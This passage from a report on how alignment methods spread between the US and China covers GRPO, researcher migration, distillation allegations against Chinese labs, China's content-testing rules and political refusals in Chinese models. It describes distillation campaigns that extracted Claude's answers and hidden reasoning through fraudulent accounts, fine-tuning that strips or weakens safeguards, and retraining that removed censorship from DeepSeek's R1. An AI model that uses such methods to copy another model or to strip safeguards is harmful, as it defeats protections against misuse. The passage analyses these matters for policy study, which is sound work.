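GRPO gets its estimate from the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model produces a group of answers, 64 per question in DeepSeek's paper, and each one receives a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes how far each answer stands above or below the group:

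advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem, and the one correct answer scores 1 while the others score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

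DeepSeek made the GRPO training method famous with its R1 model in January 2025. The company used GRPO mainly to improve reasoning, but in a final stage it also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, so GRPO counts as an alignment method too. American laboratories adopted it within months. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle replaced PPO with GRPO in its Tülu 3.1 model in February. Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus in April, and Nvidia for the largest of its Llama-Nemotron models in May. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use it.

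The three American developers almost certainly got the algorithm from DeepSeek, since they named it as their source. They might have found such a method fairly soon anyway. In 2019, researchers in Amsterdam had described a similar way of comparing answers within a group, and others had applied it to language models by early 2024. DeepSeek's contribution may have been to show that the approach worked at large scale, so others didn't have to test this themselves.

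### Joint papers and migration

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017 and stayed ahead in later years, excluding 2023 and 2024, for which the data are incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

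AI safety research is a small field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, defines safety very broadly and counts about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. Thirty percent of these articles had American authors and 12 percent had Chinese authors. Among the most-cited tenth, the shares were 44 and 18 percent. The Chinese share is probably too low because the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

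More recent figures cover AI research as a whole. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers (just under 3 percent) at the latest NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. There are no complete figures for safety research after 2022, so it is unclear whether joint safety work has grown or shrunk. Across science as a whole, co-authorship between the two countries began to fall around 2020, and China's new travel curbs on AI staff will probably add to the decline.

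Researchers who move between countries take tacit knowledge with them. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three worked elsewhere.

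Of the ten who returned, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who wrote widely cited papers during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. A headcount doesn't measure how much expertise one such person can bring home, though not all of Moonshot's work can be credited to his doctoral years. The sample includes only people who were already established in America in 2019, so it cannot show what younger researchers are choosing.

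The evidence on researchers' movements is incomplete. Between the conferences of 2019 and 2022, the share of sampled NeurIPS authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers now stay at home from the start because of visa delays, suspicion of espionage and better jobs in China. Even so, the United States relied more on Chinese graduates in 2022 than before. They made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organisations, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, compared with 27 percent in the 2019 sample.

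Some knowledge has crossed between the United States and China several times. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which have connections that let information skip layers. He later moved to the United States. Today's large language models use the same kind of connection, and in 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model around a new version of it.

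### How distillation works

Through distillation, a developer can copy behaviour from a stronger model without its research paper or the engineers who built it. The developer sends the stronger model, the teacher, many prompts and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. A developer that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, but an outside customer usually sees only the text.

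Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American firms generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers gained access through resellers that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts. Besides collecting answers to copy, they had Claude write tasks for reinforcement learning and serve as a reward model by grading other answers against a list of criteria.

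Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples can improve a model a great deal. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The original model must already be capable, because this kind of fine-tuning mostly draws out and directs abilities that the model acquired from much larger amounts of text.

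### The allegations of 2026 and the replies

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek and others were trying to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). CyberScoop reports that Anthropic published its detailed accusations the same month and later accused Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers further accusations that OpenAI and Anthropic made in September.

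| Accuser | Accused | Alleged activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning and grading | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges, aimed at coding and use of tools | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and use of tools | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts in six weeks | CyberScoop |
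| Anthropic | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests relayed through 5,380 accounts in ten days | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, and possibly others | 16,000 attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, from over 4,000 accounts | Tom's Hardware |

The 150,000 exchanges equal roughly a fifth of the approximately 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That is enough to matter if DeepSeek used them for fine-tuning, but far too few to account for everything its models can do. OpenAI said the attempts in its own case were not necessarily successful.

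After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model through a purpose-built internal platform. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, reports the accusation. It also mentions an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. A model trained on Claude's output would be expected to do this, but it could also happen by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text written by Claude. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in 2025 for traces of OpenAI's models in its own.

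Moonshot denied the charge. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, credited the company's own architecture for K3's performance (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 on other grounds but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied his company's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Other researchers pointed out that the accusers had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

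On 8 September three American security agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in a joint advisory and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The four companies did not immediately reply to questions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as one part of a Communist Party effort to make up for the shortage of chips. Directing companies in this way would go well beyond being aware of what they are doing.

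In July China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry threatened countermeasures and called distillation a neutral technique. Beijing also accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to a Deccan Chronicle headline, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). At least one, Nvidia, has done so openly, training its Llama-Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1, whose licence permits this. The Americans object to copying that violates the owner's terms and uses false accounts, so the Nvidia example does not answer their complaint.

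The dispute has stayed out of court so far. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026) that the American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A trial might have forced the accusers to show their evidence. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular laboratories through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, but outsiders cannot check this. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that when OpenAI named Moonshot on 30 September, it offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it campaigns for export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are.

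Large-scale copying probably took place, given how specific the accusations are and how many separate campaigns they describe. It is much less certain how much the copied answers improved any particular Chinese model.

### Whether safety behaviour passes to the copy

Anthropic warns that Chinese models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep its safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, though the company gives no measurements. There are good reasons to expect this loss. Some safeguards are separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and training on the model's answers does not copy them. A copy learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals. A developer that wants coding skill will send coding prompts, and it can delete any answer in which Claude declines to help.

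Further training can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. Spelda and Stritecky describe experiments in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 harmful examples broke a model's alignment, and fine-tuning on innocent examples weakened it too. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou and colleagues tested a model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found it less safe than the Llama model DeepSeek had started from.

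A copied model picks up safety behaviour when its developer includes training examples that demonstrate it. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on general instructions and found that adding a few hundred safety examples made the models substantially safer. A Chinese developer could collect such examples from Claude cheaply if it wanted them. Anthropic says the prompts it traced to DeepSeek included requests for politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which suggests that at least one developer was copying behaviour for its own aims.

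Models can sometimes pass on traits that nobody chose to transfer. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. But this worked only when both models had started from the same or nearly the same base model, which Claude and Kimi presumably did not. American safety training is therefore unlikely to spread unnoticed to Chinese models in this way.

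Comparisons of finished models cannot settle how far researchers in one country influence AI development in another. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek may have put less work into its own safeguards, which would produce the same figure.

### When a developer adopts a safety measure

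RLHF spread quickly while other safety measures have hardly spread at all. Much of the difference comes down to who gains and who pays. A developer that looks after its own interests adopts a measure when

*U* + *A* > *C*

where *U* is the gain in usefulness, measured by what customers will pay for it, *A* is the loss that the developer avoids for itself, and *C* is the safety cost. Harm to other people does not appear unless a law or the company's reputation makes the company bear some of it.

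In an example with invented numbers, a filter that blocks help with biological weapons costs a company $5 million a year and brings in an extra $1 million from business customers who like a more predictable product. The filter lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An incident would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $10 billion. The filter therefore saves the company an expected 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million a year, which brings its total gain to $2 million. Because that is less than the $5 million cost, the company leaves the filter out, even though it would spare other people an expected loss of $100 million a year.

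A liability law or a less expensive filter could change that decision. If a law made the company pay 5 percent of the damage to others, its avoided loss would rise by $5 million and it would install the filter. A foreign researcher has little say over Chinese liability law, but she may be able to lower the filter's cost. If she published a filter that cost $1.5 million a year to run, the company would adopt it even without such a law or any concern about biological weapons.

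Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was easily worth adopting, even for a company with no interest in avoiding harm, because it gave customers a model that did what they asked. For the largest InstructGPT model, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used in the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI also paid about 40 contractors. The model did slightly worse on some standard tests, but the researchers reduced this loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

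Developers have made RLHF cheaper by replacing many of the human raters with models. The savings probably help to explain DeepSeek's interest in constitutional AI, which needs fewer human judgements. Computing power is scarcer in China than in the United States, so safety measures that use a lot of it are a greater burden on developers there. American chip controls may therefore make Chinese developers less willing to adopt some American safety methods.

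Delaying a release, by contrast, doesn't benefit customers, and a competitor may use the time to overtake. Suppose the company in the illustration would earn $30 million a month from a new model while it is among the leaders. A two-month delay for safety testing would then cost it $60 million. To justify that from the company's own avoided losses alone, the testing would have to cut the chance of a $100 million incident by 60 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was only 2 percent. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in the rankings in about two months, which suggests that a model's time at the top can be that short.

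Better tools could also reduce this cost. If published tests let the company finish in three days, the delay would cost about $3 million. The same 5 percent liability would then be enough to make the delay worthwhile, provided the tests lowered the risk as much as the filter did. Without the liability, the company would still skip the tests.

There are apparent exceptions. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in September 2026, according to Concordia AI. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that, later that month, Anthropic warned that the model rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. A staged release could be the kind of costly precaution that the condition makes unlikely, but it could also be commercially convenient. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers two days after it launched K3 because it was running out of computing capacity, not because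 of a safety concern.

### Safety research that strengthens a rival

RLHF spread because it was useful, and for the same reason some people think safety researchers should publish less. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the worry that joint or published work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere from the worry that it may help a rival more than the country that did the research. The second worry applies mostly when the leading country has a technique that its rival lacks.

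Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test case because both worries have some basis. The method helped turn language models into popular products, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money and talent into the field. Chinese companies then used the published recipe to build competing assistants. On this view, researchers who meant to make AI safer also made the race faster and closer, and the gain in safety was modest. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that methods based on human preferences work well for developing products but poorly for guaranteeing safety, because raters make mistakes, reward models generalise wrongly and nobody can test every dangerous use.

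In 2023 Christiano defended the research, arguing that companies would soon have found similar ways to make their models useful, so it had sped up progress only modestly. He also thought that alignment researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study its failures and develop better ones. His first point is hard to prove, but the dates give it some support. When ChatGPT showed how valuable RLHF was, the InstructGPT paper had been public for eight months and the basic idea for five years. To keep the basic idea from China, OpenAI would have had to see its commercial value when it was being tested on a backflipping robot. Secrecy after 2022 could have protected only the finer details, many of which Meta soon published.

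Methods have moved in both directions. DeepSeek built on OpenAI's PPO to develop GRPO, which then became available to American developers. They would not have received it if both sides had kept useful methods secret, though they may still have given more than they got.

The objection to sharing research with rivals is stronger when the work is both secret and mainly useful for raising performance. RLHF proved valuable, so a laboratory that discovers such a method today has less excuse for being surprised if it does too. The objection is much weaker for research that doesn't give a rival a better model. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols comparatively suitable for cooperation. But such work adds little to what a company can sell, so a rival developer that is free to use it may still see no reason to.

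## What governments use alignment methods for

A government can give companies a reason to use alignment methods for purposes that customers would never pay for. China's government has done so since 2023, and many of the behaviours it demands are political.

RLHF can meet these demands without any change to its mathematics. Suppose a rater sees two prompts, one asking how to make a nerve agent and the other asking what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The model offers a refusal and a full answer to each, and the company's instructions tell the rater to prefer the refusal both times. The engineers then fit a reward model that scores each refusal 3 points above the answer. For either prompt, that gap corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−3), or about 95 percent, that a rater prefers the refusal. Training on those scores makes the model refuse both. If the company wanted the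 model to answer the Tiananmen question but still refuse the nerve agent one, it would rewrite the raters' instructions and repeat the training with the same algorithm.

### China's rules for public AI services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The article also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite official figures showing that 238 services completed the process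 in 2024. The total had reached 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The Measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets tests for these duties. It lists 31 risks in five groups and requires a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

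| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 140 |
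| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the full question bank must hold at least 2,000. The company must update it every month. At least 90 percent of the answers that testers sample must be free of all 31 risks.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, deal with refusals. One holds questions the model must refuse. The other holds questions it must answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". According to Tech Jacks Solutions, testers sample 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden ones and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones. A company therefore has to teach its model acceptable answers about China, because a model that avoided the subject altogether would fail.

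The standard suggests that companies do this by using the question bank to improve the model, fine-tuning it on specially labelled safety data, and correcting later problems through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chinese developers learned many of these methods from American papers and now use them to meet a legal duty in China.

The list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Officials could treat weapons advice as promotion of terrorism, or as content that some other law prohibits, but a company can fill its question bank without including any questions about pathogens. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, covered in a later section, does address such risks, but it is not binding.

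Companies that have to pass the tests, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped to write them, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard is formally a recommendation, though China Media Project says a model has to meet it to complete the filing. The regulator also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu quote its report that, during a 2025 campaign, the startup Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University, doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

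### Political refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each. They took the topics from social media events that censors had suppressed, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Some Chinese models also gave completely wrong answers more often. DeepSeek's did so about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

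Factors other than regulation could produce such a gap, including Chinese training data, weaker engineering and different customers. Pan and Xu tested these explanations by asking 30 less sensitive questions and by comparing answers in Chinese and English. The gap was much smaller on the less sensitive questions, which would be unlikely if the Chinese models were simply worse or more cautious. Asking in English reduced refusals, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that dated from before the Measures took effect, refused least, but it came out of a university, which might explain why. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

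Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared each model's responses to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the name of the government. Four Chinese models, tested in English, refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. Moonshot's Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed to official channels.

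The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 24 percent of requests to express support for it. In 2013, Pan, Gary King and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that might mobilise people. The models were less selective than those censors, and refused 42 percent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

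In this preprint, the four American models also refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, so something other than Chinese regulation must account for part of the effect. The American models may have learned from their training data that organising in China is dangerous. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models, the gap between domestic and foreign settings shrank by 42 percentage points, partly because the models were more evasive in Chinese. They gave evasive answers, such as heavily qualified advice, 23 percent of the time in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting only outright refusals therefore misses some of the content control that Chinese users face.

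A model can also answer a question by repeating the official line. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on an earlier set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading party claims in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones. CAISI is not a neutral tester. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that CAISI called these models "adversary AI", and that the president's AI Action Plan had asked for tests of their alignment with state narratives. But Pan and Xu, at American universities, also found political restrictions using a different method.

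Some of the slant enters before any alignment training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for text that overlapped with news scripted or curated by the Chinese Communist Party. They found such text in 1.64 percent of documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a Llama model on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

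American models were trained on some of this material too. Waight and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports the same difference for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. China's propaganda officials probably influenced American models unintentionally, since much of the text dates from before anyone trained chatbots on it.

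### The same models outside China

Whether a Chinese developer's restriction applies to copies of a model run abroad depends on where the developer put it. A filter on the company's own servers is not part of the model that people download. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app began answers on forbidden subjects and then deleted them, but this did not happen when people ran the downloaded model on their own machines.

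Refusals that a developer trains into a model's weights are in every copy of the model. Through an outside provider, China Media Project asked a version of DeepSeek's R1 in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The model named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures instead. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 gave much the same reply. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but added a passage about national unity.

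Distillation can even pass political refusals to a model built on a foreign one. *R1dacted* (2025) describes a test of 10,030 sensitive prompts on the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, two of which were built on Meta's Llama. In one example, a distilled model answered a sensitive question by introducing itself as an assistant developed by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's distillation data presumably included a few such replies.

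In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the process, using the company's own figures. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored replies. They had difficulty finding accurate answers to train the model on. They tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it had kept its reasoning ability.

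The episode shows that a determined foreign company can remove Beijing's content controls from a published model at modest expense. Most people who build on a Chinese model will not do this, and they may not know which subjects the model avoids. Pan and Xu found, for example, that DeepSeek's model refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a slogan praising Mao Zedong stands nearby.

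### American demands on model content

The US government also makes political demands on models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of such an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts.

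| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| Main political demand | Uphold core socialist values; no subversion or separatism | No hidden partisan or ideological judgements |
| How officials check | Filing before launch, question banks, later audits | Documents from the seller, contract terms |
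| Penalty | Fines, suspension of the service | Loss of the contract, and the cost of removing the model |

The Chinese rules reach much further than the American order. An American company may still offer the public a model with any politics it likes, and the First Amendment would make it hard for the federal government to forbid this. But the order could still affect what the public gets, because a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers. China's standard calls for answers that match "mainstream perception" and the American order calls for neutrality, and in both cases an official has to decide which answers qualify.

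American officials can also pressure companies without issuing a rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Companies also make political changes of their own. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic.

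Researchers have measured the political behaviour of Chinese models in some detail, but there seems to be no comparable work on whether the American order has changed any model's answers.

### What each government says it wants

Article 3 of China's Interim Measures says that the state gives equal weight to development and security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. It can cover a reliable product, protection from hackers and the stability of party rule, and the word by itself does not show which of these an official means.

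Chinese officials' statements about loss of control have become more prominent. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and similar remarks, such as a Chinese ambassador's statement to the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI wants governments to coordinate on AI and chose quotations that suggest China is willing.

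In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a ranking of AI risks. A ranking is better evidence of priorities than a speech, because an institution that ranks risks has to put some of them low. According to Concordia AI, CAICT weighed how bad each harm would be, how likely it was, and how mature the technology was. Severe and likely harms that already occur in current systems came first. Leaks of data from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. Loss of control was a medium to low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, though CAICT rated the possible harm as very high and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

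The people who made the ranking had heard the arguments. According to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they came from CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance, and they cited German and American research. They also listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks. Yet while CAICT's own benchmark included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity in April 2024, an update a year later reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

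Xi's speech came eight months after the ranking, and in October the commerce ministry gave human control as one aim of its proposed export rules. Both suggest that officials are paying more attention to the subject, but neither ranks loss of control against other risks. The content standard companies must meet still includes no test for loss of control.

CAICT's reasoning leaves room for foreign researchers to change which risk officials put first without changing the officials' values. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials expect 100 data leaks a year, each doing 1 unit of harm, and think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a loss of control doing 100,000 units of harm. The expected yearly harm is 100 units from leaks and 10 from loss of control, so they put leaks first. If experiments convinced them that the chance was 1 in 500, the expected harm from loss of control would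 rise to 200 units, and they would put that first.

The American government puts leadership in AI first. A January 2025 executive order made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan that July was titled "Winning the Race". The plan also called for research on making AI systems understandable and controllable, and for testing whether frontier models could help someone build weapons. Officials have been much less willing to accept binding limits. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralized governance of AI by international bodies.

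Russia's national AI strategy, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, stresses technological independence. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin complained that Western models ignored Russian culture and called for Russian alternatives. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer Russian-language questions about political figures. It cautions that some refusals may mean only that a model did not recognise the person.

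### Aims that overlap and aims that conflict

Safety work from one country can be useful in another even when their governments want very different things from their models. A method that reduces hallucination, for example, is as useful in China as in the United States. The Chinese standard requires companies to reduce errors and make answers more helpful, and CAICT found that all fifteen models it tested hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. China Media Project says that Beijing's standards are worlds apart from what Western developers mean by safety, which is true of political content but not of these requirements.

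The two governments also share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists and criminals. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government warned of growing risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. The same month CAICT, a Chinese state institute, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, in which people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. An American safeguard that lowered this rate would serve one of CAICT's stated aims.

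The two governments agree on less than their shared vocabulary suggests. According to China Media Project, sample questions sold as a supplement to the Chinese standard treat academic research and public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism". Both governments would want a model to refuse to help with a bomb, but they would disagree about whether it should refuse to help with an art exhibition.

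Safety work may be useful for something its inventor opposes, which is a more serious worry than its being useless. Many researchers are trying to make refusals more precise, so that a model declines to explain a nerve agent but still helps with chemistry homework. A Chinese company needs the same precision to refuse 95 percent of one question bank and no more than 5 percent of the other. When Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four recognised 95 percent of the non-mobilising criticism as such, although the models often refused to help with it. Better training could close that gap. Users could then criticise the government more freely, but the remaining censorship would be harder to notice.

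An American researcher who publishes such a method may add little to censorship. Chinese internet companies were blocking political content long before RLHF, and the standard still requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords. Without these methods, the companies would restrict their models with cruder tools and block more harmless questions.

Every government is often said to want AI it can control, and there is some evidence that Beijing and Washington both do. China's white paper calls for weapons to stay under human control, and the American plan funds research on control. But a controllable system obeys whoever is in charge of it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, both sides wanted a model that followed instructions but disagreed about which ones. Commanders will also be more willing to deploy an autonomous weapon that reliably follows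 orders, so a rival may see an advance in control as military assistance.

Governments can turn some research to these conflicting uses much more easily than other research. A developer in Hangzhou can use a set of test questions about nerve agents to find out whether its model is dangerous, but the questions are of almost no use to a censor. A general method for making models obey is useful for nearly everything a government might want to do, including surveillance and war.

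## What Chinese developers do about severe risks

Chinese companies must test their models' political answers before launch, but no binding rule requires them to test whether a model could escape its operators' control or help someone make a virus. Their work on severe risks is therefore largely voluntary, so it is a good place to look for safety practices adopted from abroad. By late 2026 Chinese institutions had borrowed foreign thresholds and tests quite freely. There was less evidence that companies had changed their releases, and most of it dated from after July 2026.

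### How a frontier safety policy works

In a frontier safety policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a good policy as measuring both how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. If the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. If the developer cannot make the safeguards good enough, it pauses development or release.

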